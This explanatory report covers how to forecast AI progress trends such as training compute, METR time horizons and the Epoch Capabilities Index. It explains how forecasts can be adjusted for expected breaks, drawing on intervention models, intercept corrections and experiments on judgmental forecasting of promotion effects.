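# Adjusting trend forecasts of AI capabilities for expected breaks

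## The trend lines and the ways they can break

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by fitting a line to its past values and extending that line. Forecasters of AI progress rely on it because several measures of that progress have stayed close to a straight line for years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) pooled the test results of 179 AI models, found that the ability of the best ones had risen at a steady rate, and extended that trend by three years. On that projection, models in October 2028 would have roughly even odds of completing software tasks that take a person 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. A baseline forecast is a projection like this one, which extends the past trend without adjustment. Ho and colleagues called theirs naive because it leaves out what drives the trend and what might slow it.

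Forecasters can sometimes foresee an event that will disrupt a trend. A government may restrict exports of AI chips, developers may run short of text to train on, funding for larger data centres may shrink, or a laboratory may find a better way to train models. Any of these could cause a break, which is a lasting or temporary departure of a series from the path its past trend implies. The forecaster then has to decide how far to adjust the forecast before any data on the break exist. That requires an estimate of the event effect, the difference between what happens with the event and what would have happened without it, although nobody can observe both outcomes. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that compute trends carry genuine predictive signal, but they also call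 for monitoring that can detect discontinuities "rather than just extrapolate trends".

### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

AI quantities such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, grow too much for an ordinary chart. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, a small image-recognition network from 2010 took about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations to train. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. On an ordinary axis one metre tall, with Grok 4 at the top, the 2010 network would sit less than a trillionth of a metre above zero.

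On a logarithmic scale, each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, usually ten, so the distance from 1 to 10 equals the distance from 10 to 100. A straight line on such a chart means growth by a constant factor every year, which is exponential growth, and a steeper line means a larger factor.

People quote the steepness either as a yearly factor or as a doubling time, the time in which the quantity doubles. If the quantity multiplies by *g* each year, then

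doubling time in years = log 2 ÷ log *g*

With *g* = 5, the doubling time is 0.301 ÷ 0.699 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. A doubling time of *d* days corresponds to a yearly factor of 2 to the power 365/*d*.

### Training compute, the time horizon and the ECI

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (the most capable ones at any given time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Over three years, compute would grow 64-fold at the low end of that interval and 216-fold at the high end. For AI models of all kinds, training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. Many of the underlying figures are estimates, and Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's data month by month, warns that those for recent and undisclosed models may still change. The newest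 points, which a forecaster would check for a break, are therefore also the least reliable.

The best-known trend in AI ability itself, as opposed to inputs such as compute, comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' completion times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that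 predicted chance is 50%.

For OpenAI's GPT-5, that length was about 2 hours 17 minutes. The figure measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can work unattended, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. It also averages over very uneven performance. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Each task is self-contained and a program can score it, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

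METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, or growth of about 6.9-fold a year.

The third series draws on many tests at once. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions or tasks, stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach that point within two years of release. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who assume that

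score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues searched for the values that best reproduce 1,324 recorded scores on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link the benchmarks they took. The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which fits some cases badly. For example, Claude models beat their predicted scores on one coding benchmark and fell short on one that uses images.

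Epoch AI reports that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, may be improving faster still. METR estimated that they are now improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.

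The ECI doesn't need a logarithmic axis because its scale already behaves like a logarithmic one. Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with METR's time horizons and found that each extra unit of ability corresponds to multiplying the horizon by a constant factor. Their trend of 0.55 units a year, on the scale used in their paper, corresponds to a horizon that grows 7.6-fold a year, doubling about every four months. This is close to METR's own slope, but it is hardly independent confirmation, because Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to METR's data.

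### Kinds of break

Suppose a quantity stands at 100 today and has been doubling every year. The kinds of break change its next four years as follows.

| | Today | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline forecast | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Temporary pulse: half the baseline in year 2 only | 100 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Level shift: half the baseline from year 2 on | 100 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
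| Slope change: doubling takes two years after year 1 | 100 | 200 | 283 | 400 | 566 |
| Approach to a ceiling of 1,000 | 100 | 182 | 308 | 471 | 640 |
| Measurement break: a new test reads 1.5 times higher from year 2 | 100 | 200 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 |

In a temporary pulse, the series leaves its path and comes back. A level shift moves the line up or down once and leaves its slope unchanged. The quantity in the example still doubles every year, but it reaches each value a year late from then on. A permanent halving delays any exponential trend by exactly one doubling time, which for training compute at its current slope would be 5.2 months. A slope change makes the line steeper or flatter from some date on. In the example the line gets flatter, so the delay grows by half a year for every year that passes.

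These cases are hard to tell apart from early data. In year 2 the pulse and the level shift both give 200, and in year 3 the level shift and the slope change both give 400. By year 4 the pulse case is back at the baseline, while the slope change case is almost two thirds below it. A forecaster who has to decide before then has to reason about the cause of the break, including whether it will persist and whether it acts once or every year.

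A series grows more and more slowly as it approaches a ceiling. The shortfall in year 1 is only 9%, which ordinary noise would hide. METR says it doesn't fit such a curve to its time horizons because it has seen no sign of slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. Forecasters therefore need evidence other than the curve to estimate the ceiling.

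Epoch AI argues on economic grounds, for example, that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. The length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year and would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. The limit would change the slope of the total compute trend, reducing yearly growth from fivefold to about 3.6-fold (5 divided by 1.4) and lengthening the doubling time from 5.2 to 6.5 months. Developers could offset this by adding chips faster.

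### Breaks in the measurement

A measurement break occurs when the measuring instrument changes but the quantity's trend stays the same. In the table's last row, the quantity keeps doubling every year, but joining the old readings to the new ones makes it appear to triple between years 1 and 2.

METR's series had a break of this sort in January 2026. Most tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), and models were becoming too capable for them. METR therefore released Time Horizon 1.1, which has a larger set of tasks and more long ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same. That raises the estimated yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold, and extending both lines for two years gives a horizon 2.2 times as long on the new one. METR publishes the old and new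 series separately, which makes forecasters less likely to join them by accident.

The best models were soon completing almost all of the larger set as well, and the same progress report described it as nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, described the effect on the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was a horizon of about 12 hours with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, that interval covers some 16 months of progress, so a level shift worth a year could go undetected. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

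In November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities stayed on their exponential trend, but judgment lagged. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. A time horizon therefore depends on the mix of tasks used to measure it, and changing that mix can move the trend line even if the models stay the same.

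Such choices affect the level of METR's trend more than its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, an untested bias that could affect the slope.

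Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a problem with the logarithmic scale itself. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. If models improved at a steady rate, their horizons would rise quickly from 3 to 30 minutes and then appear to slow down, and a forecaster could mistake this effect of the scale for a break in the trend.

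### Certain events and possible ones

Some breaks follow from an event that has happened or has a fixed date, so only its effect is unknown. Others depend on an event that may never occur. Suppose that in the example above, an event that would halve the quantity has a 30% chance of happening in year 2. The average forecast is 340, but the outcome will be 400 or 200. A single adjusted line through 340 matches neither outcome, so it often makes more sense to give a forecast for each case along with its probability. For policy work, Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend forecasts that answer conditional questions, such as how the trend would change under different levels of investment.

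Forecasters usually know when an export control will start, because governments publish the rule and its starting date, but they don't know what effect it will have. The control causes a level shift in the affected country's compute if it removes a fixed share of the chips once, and a slope change if it withholds each new generation of chips.

A compute slowdown is a downward change in the slope of an input trend, and its likely causes are easier to foresee than its date. The leading laboratories have grown faster than the world's total stock of AI chips, and Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on chip production once they hold a much larger share of that stock. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

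Data exhaustion could break a capability trend because people have written only a limited amount of text for models to train on. Whether it does depends on whether developers find substitutes before they run out.

New training methods are the hardest breaks to forecast. Nobody can be sure that one will arrive, and if it does, it may raise the trend line once or steepen it for years. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, thinks extrapolation works well for the pace of progress on tasks that AI can already do to some degree, but badly for tasks it cannot do at all. He points to a 2016 table of what AI systems could and couldn't do, which didn't mention programming, mathematics or image generation. He expects many more sudden gains of this sort over the coming decade. A forecaster who agrees still can't date the next method, and can at best look at how often such methods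 have appeared before.

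## Statistical methods for building a known break into a forecast

### Intervention models

A forecaster can build a break into a trend by giving it a term of its own in the equation. Box and Tiao set out the standard way to do this in *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems* (1975), which they applied to smog in Los Angeles and to changes in the consumer price index. Their intervention model splits a series into two parts:

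*Y* = *m* + *N*

*Y* is the observed quantity or, more often, its logarithm. *N* is the course it would have taken without the event, and *m* is the effect of the event, which is zero until the event happens. The forecaster uses knowledge of the event to choose a shape for *m*, then estimates the size of *m* from the data. The textbook chapter *Time Series Regression Models* gives the common shapes, shown here with *k* as the number of periods since the event.

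| Term | Event effect after *k* periods | Kind of break |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse | ω when *k* = 0, then zero | Temporary pulse |
| Fading pulse | ωδᵏ | Sudden change that dies away |
| Step | ω | Level shift |
| Gradual step | ω(1 − δᵏ) ÷ (1 − δ) | Level shift that builds up over time |
| Ramp | ω*k* | Slope change |

If the series is in natural logarithms, a step of ω multiplies the original values by e to the power ω, so a step of −0.69 halves them. METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, or grows by 1.93 log units a year, so a ramp of −0.97 a year would halve its growth rate. In the gradual shapes, δ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the change takes effect. Half of the final change occurs within log 0.5 ÷ log δ periods, which is 3.1 periods if δ is 0.8 and 6.6 if it is 0.9. If the event takes a known time to act, the forecaster starts the term later.

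The chapter's main example is the distance that US airline passengers flew each month from January 1996 to May 2005. In the fitted model, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cause a 31% fall in that month and then a fading pulse with δ = 0.81. On that estimate, traffic was 20% below its expected path one month later, 8% below after six months and 2% below after a year. But the estimate uses more than three years of data from after the attacks. A forecaster in September 2001 knew the date of the break but had no data from which to estimate ω or δ.

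### Intercept corrections

Forecasters who can't wait three years often use a cruder fix. They take the model's latest error, the gap between the observation and the prediction, and add it to the forecasts that follow. This is called an intercept correction because it changes the equation's constant term, or intercept. *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) shows that if the constant changed once, before the forecast date, adding the latest error at every future step removes the bias completely. But the latest error contains that period's random noise as well as the break, and the correction carries the noise into every later forecast. This more than doubles the variance of the forecast errors, even if no break occurred.

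Clements and Hendry tested this on British wages, prices and unemployment. They estimated a model on data up to the end of 1979 and made forecasts up to 12 quarters ahead, through early 1993. The model included a long-run relationship between the three variables, which seems to have changed in the 1980s, so the forecasts kept moving back towards the old relationship. Wage forecasts for 12 quarters ahead were about 9% too high on average.

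Adding the latest error cut that bias to about 3%, but raised the standard deviation of the errors from about 4% to 12%. Adding the average of the last four errors gave a bias of 4% and a standard deviation of 8%. The root-mean-square error, which combines bias and spread, was 9.6% without correction, 12.6% with the latest error and 9.0% with the four-quarter average. At this horizon, correcting by the latest error made the wage forecasts worse, and correcting by the average made them only slightly better. Corrections helped more at shorter horizons.

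A forecaster can also tell from a series of errors which kind of break has occurred. An unadjusted trend line misses by about the same proportion each time after a level shift, but by more and more after a slope change. Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, infer that a trend has changed when successive errors have the same sign and keep growing. They first offset the errors one by one with intercept corrections, then replace the corrections with a fitted path for the new trend.

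For a policy change that has not yet happened, Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, suggest combining a statistical forecast with a causal model. A statistical model that ignores causes may forecast best, because every causal model is partly wrong. But it can't predict the effect of a new policy, so the forecaster takes that effect from a causal model and adds it to the statistical forecast. For AI, the fitted trend would supply the baseline forecast and a causal model would supply the effect of the event. For a compute slowdown, that effect depends on pass-through, the share of a change in compute growth that shows up in capability growth.

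### Strategies for interrupted series

The COVID-19 pandemic left a known interruption in many time series. *Forecasting interrupted time series* (Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar, 2024) compares six ways of handling such an interruption.

| Strategy | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Highly adaptive model, which relies mostly on recent data | A break with unknown timing or complex effects, or a future unlike the past | Takes time to adjust, can chase noise and loses older patterns |
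| Intervention model | A break with a simple, known shape | Ranges are too narrow if the effect outlasts the event |
| Treat the disrupted period as missing | Forecasts for the time after the disruption | Gives no forecast of the disruption, and someone must judge when it ended |
| Replace the disrupted data with estimates of what would have happened | The same purpose, with models that can't handle gaps | Ranges are too narrow because the model treats estimates as data |
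| Give the disrupted data less weight | A compromise between adaptive and intervention models | Most forecasting software doesn't support it |
| Average several of these | Uncertainty about which one to use | Mixes forecasts of what will happen with forecasts of what would have happened |

They tried most of these on monthly visitor numbers to Australia, which closed its borders in March 2020. The intervention model had a step for the closure and a ramp for the recovery that began in October 2021. By the end of 2020, the step could be estimated from many months of closed borders, and the forecasts for 2021 were fairly good. The forecasts for 2022 were very poor because the model had only three months of data on the recovery and greatly overestimated the ramp's slope. A forecaster who fits a new trend to the first three AI models after a breakthrough risks the same error.

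A second series is the daily number of pedestrians in Melbourne, which went through six lockdowns. An intervention model with one term for lockdown days did a little better than an adaptive model, except around the first lockdown. Many people had started staying at home more than a week before that lockdown's official date, and many were slow to return afterwards. For later lockdowns, the model could use data from earlier ones. Similarly, AI forecasters can use data from the first two rounds of export controls to estimate the effect of the third, but have no earlier round to use for the first.

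### What a new kind of event leaves unknown

An intervention model needs a date, a shape and a size for the break. Even when the date is known and the mechanism suggests a shape, the size normally has to come from earlier events of the same kind. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list the requirements for predicting a break. The break must be predictable, and relevant information must exist and be available in time. The forecaster also needs a model that uses the information and a workable method for choosing that model. The forecasts must be accurate enough to be useful, with a sound measure of their uncertainty.

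Their example is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Nobody had the information to predict the earthquake that caused it. After the earthquake, instruments like those already in the Pacific could have warned of the wave, but the Indian Ocean had none. With such instruments, physical models can now predict where and when a tsunami will strike to within a fairly small range. Economists are much less well equipped, and the three authors say they have no clear-cut economic example of a break forecast before it occurred.

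Information useful for predicting a break is often missing from the data that forecasters normally use. For example, British demand for money shifted after a 1984 law allowed banks to pay interest on sight deposits, and forecasters could not have learned from past prices and incomes that the law was coming. People may also respond to a credible forecast by preventing the break, which makes a good forecast look wrong.

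If an AI chip rule has no comparable predecessor, forecasters have to estimate the size of its effect from a causal model, looser analogies or judgment. Judgment is a weak substitute, since De Baets and Harvey conclude in *Incorporating external factors into time series forecasts* (2023) that people's adjustments for external events are generally flawed and inconsistent.

### Double counting

When an event has happened before, the past trend already includes its effects, so adding them to the forecast can count them twice. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Our quest for robust time series forecasting at scale* (2017) describes a procedure that avoids this. The forecasters estimate the effect, remove it from the past data, forecast the cleaned series and then add the effect back where they expect it to recur.

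AI trends are harder to clean, because nobody knows exactly how much each new training method contributed. A forecaster can still work out what the fitted line contains. Suppose that the logarithm of a capability measure grows by *g* a year between breaks, and that level shifts arrive at an average rate of *r* a year with an average log size of *m*. Over a long period the fitted slope, *b*, is then

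*b* = *g* + *rm*

Now suppose the forecaster expects *K* breaks of this kind over the next *T* years. The expected growth is *gT* + *Km*. Replacing *g* with *b* − *rm* gives

expected log growth = *bT* + (*K* − *rT*)*m*

The baseline forecast is *bT*, so the right adjustment is (*K* − *rT*)*m*. A forecaster who adds the full *Km* has counted *rTm* twice.

Suppose new training paradigms arrive every four years on average and each triples the measure. Over a four-year forecast, *rT* is 1. If the forecaster expects one new paradigm, *K* is also 1 and the adjustment is zero, however impressive the paradigm may be. A forecaster who expects two should triple the baseline forecast. One who is sure that none will arrive should cut the baseline to a third, even though leaving it unadjusted may seem more cautious.

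The rule holds on average over many breaks, but AI trends contain few. If a three-year record contains one break, the estimated rate is one every three years, but a 95% interval runs from about one in 120 years to almost two a year. The effect on the slope also depends on where the break falls. In a line fitted by least squares to evenly spaced data, a level shift in the middle of the record adds one and a half times as much to the slope as the same shift would add on average across all positions. A shift nine tenths of the way through adds only about half that average, so the line may not fully reflect a very recent breakthrough.

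The rule also applies only to level shifts. If each new paradigm permanently steepened the trend, past data would curve upwards, and a straight-line forecast would leave out any further steepening.

Prophet, a Facebook forecasting tool described in *Forecasting at Scale* (Taylor and Letham, 2017), lets analysts enter the dates of product launches and other events that changed a trend's slope. Its central forecast continues the latest slope. To estimate the range around that forecast, Prophet simulates random future slope changes with the same average frequency and size as past ones. Upward and downward changes are equally likely, so they widen the range without moving its centre. Taylor and Letham call the assumption that this pattern will continue fairly strong, and they don't expect the ranges to be exact.

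Some evidence suggests that allowing for unknown future breaks improves forecasts. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) used the size and duration of past breaks to allow for new ones in the interest rate on US Treasury bills. Their forecasts beat those from methods that ignore breaks, particularly at long horizons.

### Weighing one new case against a base rate

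Both *r* and *m* are base rates, meaning the frequency and the average effect of an event in comparable past cases. Every new case should change them a little. If the uncertainty about the average effect and the spread of single cases both follow a normal distribution, the updated estimate is

new estimate = μ + *w*(*x* − μ), where *w* = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Here μ is the old base rate and *x* is the effect in the new case. The standard deviation τ measures how uncertain the base rate is, and σ measures how widely single cases vary around their average. The weight *w* on the new case shrinks as σ grows, because an extreme result is weak evidence about the average when extreme results are common.

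Suppose that past supply restrictions have lowered output by 0.20 log units on average, or 18%, with τ = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, and that a new restriction lowers output by 0.80 log units, or 55%. The new case gets a weight of 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1, so the estimated average effect rises to 0.26 log units, a fall in output of 23%. This equals the plain average of the new case and nine past cases, because nine cases with a spread of 0.3 give a base rate with an uncertainty of 0.1. If single cases varied less, with σ = 0.1, the weight would be 0.5 and the estimate would rise to 0.50.

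The forecast for the next restriction remains very uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 0.31, because cases differ from one another even when their average is well known.

When the new data are an early measurement of the event being forecast, the unknown is the effect of that one event, so τ becomes the spread between events (0.3) and σ becomes the measurement error. If that error is 0.1, the measurement gets a weight of 0.9. Wide variation between past cases is therefore a reason to give little weight to one more case, but also to move away from the base rate quickly once there are good data on the event itself.

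### A forecast with two branches

Suppose a forecaster in early 2026 wants to know how much METR's time horizon will grow in two years. The doubling time is 131 days, and the forecaster sees a 40% chance that the growth rate will halve after one year, lengthening the doubling time to 262 days. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post from that time, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on compute. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues still described the capabilities they test as improving rapidly.

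At 131 days per doubling, the horizon grows 6.9-fold a year. At 262 days it grows 2.6-fold. The branches are therefore

no slowdown (60%): 6.9 × 6.9 ≈ 48-fold

slowdown after one year (40%): 6.9 × 2.6 ≈ 18-fold

The arithmetic mean is 0.6 × 48 + 0.4 × 18, or about 36-fold. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is about 32-fold. The median and the most likely outcome are both 48-fold, because the branch without a slowdown has more than half the probability.

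The differences are large when measured in hours. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a summary of the January 2026 update, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. From that starting point, one branch reaches about 254 hours (roughly six working weeks) and the other about 97 hours (roughly two and a half working weeks). The arithmetic mean is 191 hours.

The arithmetic mean minimises the expected squared error in hours, the geometric mean minimises the expected squared error in log units, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. A reader who sees only "36-fold" can't tell which of these the forecaster meant, or that the forecast gives a 60% chance of a higher figure. Someone deciding whether to prepare for month-long tasks needs the probability of reaching that length, which requires a distribution over both branches.

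A full distribution also has to include uncertainty within each branch. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed METR's doubling time by less than 10%, but a 10% change would move the 48-fold branch down to 33-fold or up to 73-fold, depending on its direction. If the standard deviation within each branch exceeds a factor of about 1.6, the distribution's two peaks merge and the most likely outcome falls below 48-fold.

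### Delays and breaks that occur together

A delay between the cause and its effect on growth brings the slowdown branch closer to the baseline. If the cause arrives after one year but takes six months to affect growth, perhaps because developers have stockpiled chips, the slowdown branch rises from 18-fold to 29-fold and the arithmetic mean from 36-fold to 40-fold. A gradual effect gives a similar result, with the branch ending at about 31-fold if half of the slowdown takes hold within six months, half of the rest within the next six, and so on. With a delay of a year or more, the cause would not affect a two-year forecast, even if the forecaster were certain that it would occur.

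Outcomes in the slowdown branch vary more when the slowdown's date is uncertain. If the 40% chance is spread evenly over the two years, the geometric mean stays at 32-fold, because the slowdown still lasts one year on average. But an immediate slowdown would leave the total at 6.9-fold, while one just before the end would hardly reduce the total.

Several breaks may also share a cause. A recession could both shrink funding for data centres and delay new chip factories. Suppose two events each have a 40% chance of happening, and each would halve the two-year total.

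| Outcome | If the events are independent | If they always occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Neither event: 48-fold | 36% | 60% |
| One event: 24-fold | 48% | 0% |
| Both events: 12-fold | 16% | 40% |
| Median | 24-fold | 48-fold |
| Geometric mean | 27-fold | 27-fold |

The geometric mean is the same in both columns, but the chance of the worst outcome is two and a half times as high when the events occur together. A forecaster who estimates each break separately and multiplies the probabilities will understate that chance. Breaks can also offset each other, for example if a chip shortage pushes developers to find training methods that need fewer chips. Assigning probabilities to whole scenarios, such as a recession with all its consequences, is therefore safer than treating each break as independent.

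## Laboratory experiments on judging the effect of an event

When neither past data nor a causal model gives the size of an event's effect, someone has to estimate it by judgment. Most experiments on how well people do this use sales promotions, because companies run them often and usually forecast the resulting sales by adding a judged uplift to a statistical forecast. The researchers generally simulate the sales, so they know the true effect.

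### Statistical forecasts as a starting point

*Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events* (Goodwin and Fildes, 1999) found that people made poor use of statistical forecasts that predicted what sales would be without a promotion. They changed these forecasts in normal periods, when the forecasts were highly reliable. In promotion periods, people ignored the forecasts instead of starting from them and adding the expected uplift. The experiment varied the noise in the series, the complexity of its pattern and how well the information about promotions predicted sales. Having a statistical forecast helped under only some of these conditions.

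Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal (2015), in *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, report that participants looked for the past promotion most like the coming one and copied its total sales rather than its uplift over the baseline. Participants didn't do this in very noisy series, where past promotions were hard to see. Copying the total does little harm if normal sales are flat, but in a growing series it leaves out all the growth since the earlier promotion. The task's wording may have encouraged the habit, since it asked participants for their own forecast rather than an adjustment to the one on the screen.

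*Forecasting from time series subject to sporadic perturbations* (De Baets and Harvey, 2018) compared several kinds of statistical support. De Baets's thesis, *Allowing for promotion effects in forecasting* (2016), gives the details. In the main experiment, 153 students saw charts of 50 periods with normal sales of about 300 units. Either 5 or 20 of the periods had promotions, and bars showed how much the company had spent on each. The students forecast sales for the next two periods, one with a promotion and one without. The promotions in the forecast periods added about 75 units on average.

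One group had no statistical forecast, another had a crude one that treated promotion periods like any others, and a third had one based on data with promotion effects removed. In a follow-up, 50 more students received a forecast that included the correct effect of the coming promotion. The table gives the errors in units, and a negative bias means forecasts were too low.

| Statistical forecast provided | Average error, ignoring sign | Bias in promotion periods | Bias in normal periods |
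|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | −9.5 | +15.4 |
| Crude | 28.8 | −5.4 | +14.1 |
| Cleansed | 28.6 | −8.9 | +11.1 |
| Cleansed, with the promotion effect added | 22.8 | −0.4 | +1.0 |

In the first three groups, the students' forecasts were too low for promotion periods and too high for normal ones. On average, they put the difference at about 54 units, when it was about 75. The crude and cleansed forecasts improved accuracy by about the same amount, and De Baets and Harvey attribute the gain to less random scatter, not less bias. The forecast that included the promotion effect was the only one that almost removed the bias, and it cut the scatter by about a fifth.

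Even then, most students would have done better by changing nothing. In normal periods, the cleansed forecast had an average error of 4 to 8 units, compared with 24 to 29 after the students adjusted it.

De Baets and Harvey explain the biases by anchoring, which means starting from a salient number and adjusting too little. Here the anchor would be the average of the whole series, which lies between the normal level and the promotion level. If a series contains fewer promotions, its average is closer to the normal level, so forecasts should improve for normal periods and get worse for promotions. As predicted, with 5 promotions instead of 20, the bias in normal periods fell from 17 units to 10, while the shortfall in promotion periods rose from 6 to 10.

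The benefit of a crude forecast is less certain. In three earlier experiments in the thesis, each person made some forecasts with a crude statistical forecast and some without. In the first two, the crude forecast made people less accurate in both normal and promotion periods. In the third, which had fewer promotions, it made no difference in normal periods but raised the average error in promotion periods from 26 units to 31. De Baets suggests that the crude forecast, which usually lies near the average of the series, kept people from adjusting far enough.

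### When people know the average effect

In those experiments, people had to work out the usual effect of a promotion from a chart. In *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal (2019) instead told participants the average effect.

The 126 participants were management students in Britain and Turkey, and all had studied some forecasting. Each played a forecaster at a company that supplies supermarkets and made forecasts for 12 products that were about to go on promotion. For each product, the screen showed 24 periods of sales, including one past promotion, and a statistical forecast that left promotions out. Participants learned from the briefing that promotions raised sales by 50% on average. This was true of the simulated data, in which sales started at about 200 units and a promotion added between 80 and 120.

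The screen also showed up to four statements about the coming promotion, for example that its budget was twice the usual size or that a hoped-for celebrity endorsement had fallen through. None of the statements affected the simulated sales.

The best forecast was therefore an uplift of about 50% every time. In the weighting formula from the previous section, τ is close to zero when the average is known, so the one past promotion should get almost no weight. Participants should also have ignored the statements, because they had no evidence of how much factors such as celebrities or large budgets matter. Some of the promotions behind the 50% average might also have had these, so adjusting for them could count them twice.

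The median adjustment was 30%, and only a quarter of adjustments were above 50%. Disbelief doesn't explain this, since participants' own median guess before the task was also 50%. The analysis left out 14 people, mainly those whose average adjustment was below zero, so the median for the whole group was probably no higher. Paying participants for accuracy made no significant difference. Preliminary experiments with more than 200 people gave consistent results, including versions with an average uplift of 80% or a trend in the data.

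Psychologists call this neglect of the base rate, meaning that people give too little weight to a known average and too much to the details of the case in front of them. People's sales forecasts were about 10% lower when they saw four negative statements than when they saw four positive ones. Even when positive and negative statements balanced, their estimates were worse than when they saw no statements.

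### Anchoring or the weight of bad news

Neglect of the average explains why the estimates varied, but not why most were too low. Fildes and colleagues think people anchored on the statistical forecast and chose a number between it and sales in the last promotion. Suppose the statistical forecast is 200 and the last promotion sold 300. Someone who goes 60% of the way from 200 to 300 forecasts 260, an uplift of 30%. If the statistical forecast were 220, the same rule would give 268, an uplift of only 22%.

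Under the rule, a higher statistical forecast should bring a smaller percentage adjustment, and a more successful past promotion should bring a larger one. The data supported both predictions. To test the first, the researchers randomly moved some statistical forecasts up or down by 20 to 30 units, which helped separate the forecasts' influence from that of the latest sales figure.

However, the effects were smaller than the rule implies. If the last promotion had doubled sales instead of raising them by half, going 60% of the way would raise the forecast by 23%. According to the fitted model, participants' forecasts rose by only about 8%. Some participants may have followed the rule while others did something else.

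A stronger reaction to bad news than to good news does not explain the result. Such a reaction would have lowered the average estimate, because positive and negative statements were equally common. But one extra positive statement moved forecasts more than one extra negative statement did, and two extra positive statements moved them about as much as two extra negative ones.

Psychologists disagree about how anchoring works. One account is that people move away from the anchor step by step and stop at the first value that seems plausible. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* argues for discarding the current version of that account, but still describes adjustment models as the most promising approach. Forecasts can be too close to a baseline whichever account is right.

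### The experiment with executives

For their second experiment, Fildes and colleagues recruited 30 executives from a forecasting module of an MBA course and split them at random into two groups. One group saw a past promotion but no statements, while the other saw statements for some of the products but no past promotion. Both groups knew the average uplift was 50%.

| | Past promotion only | Statements only |
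|---|---|---|
| Median adjustment | 43% | 34% |
| Mean adjustment | 52% | 47% |

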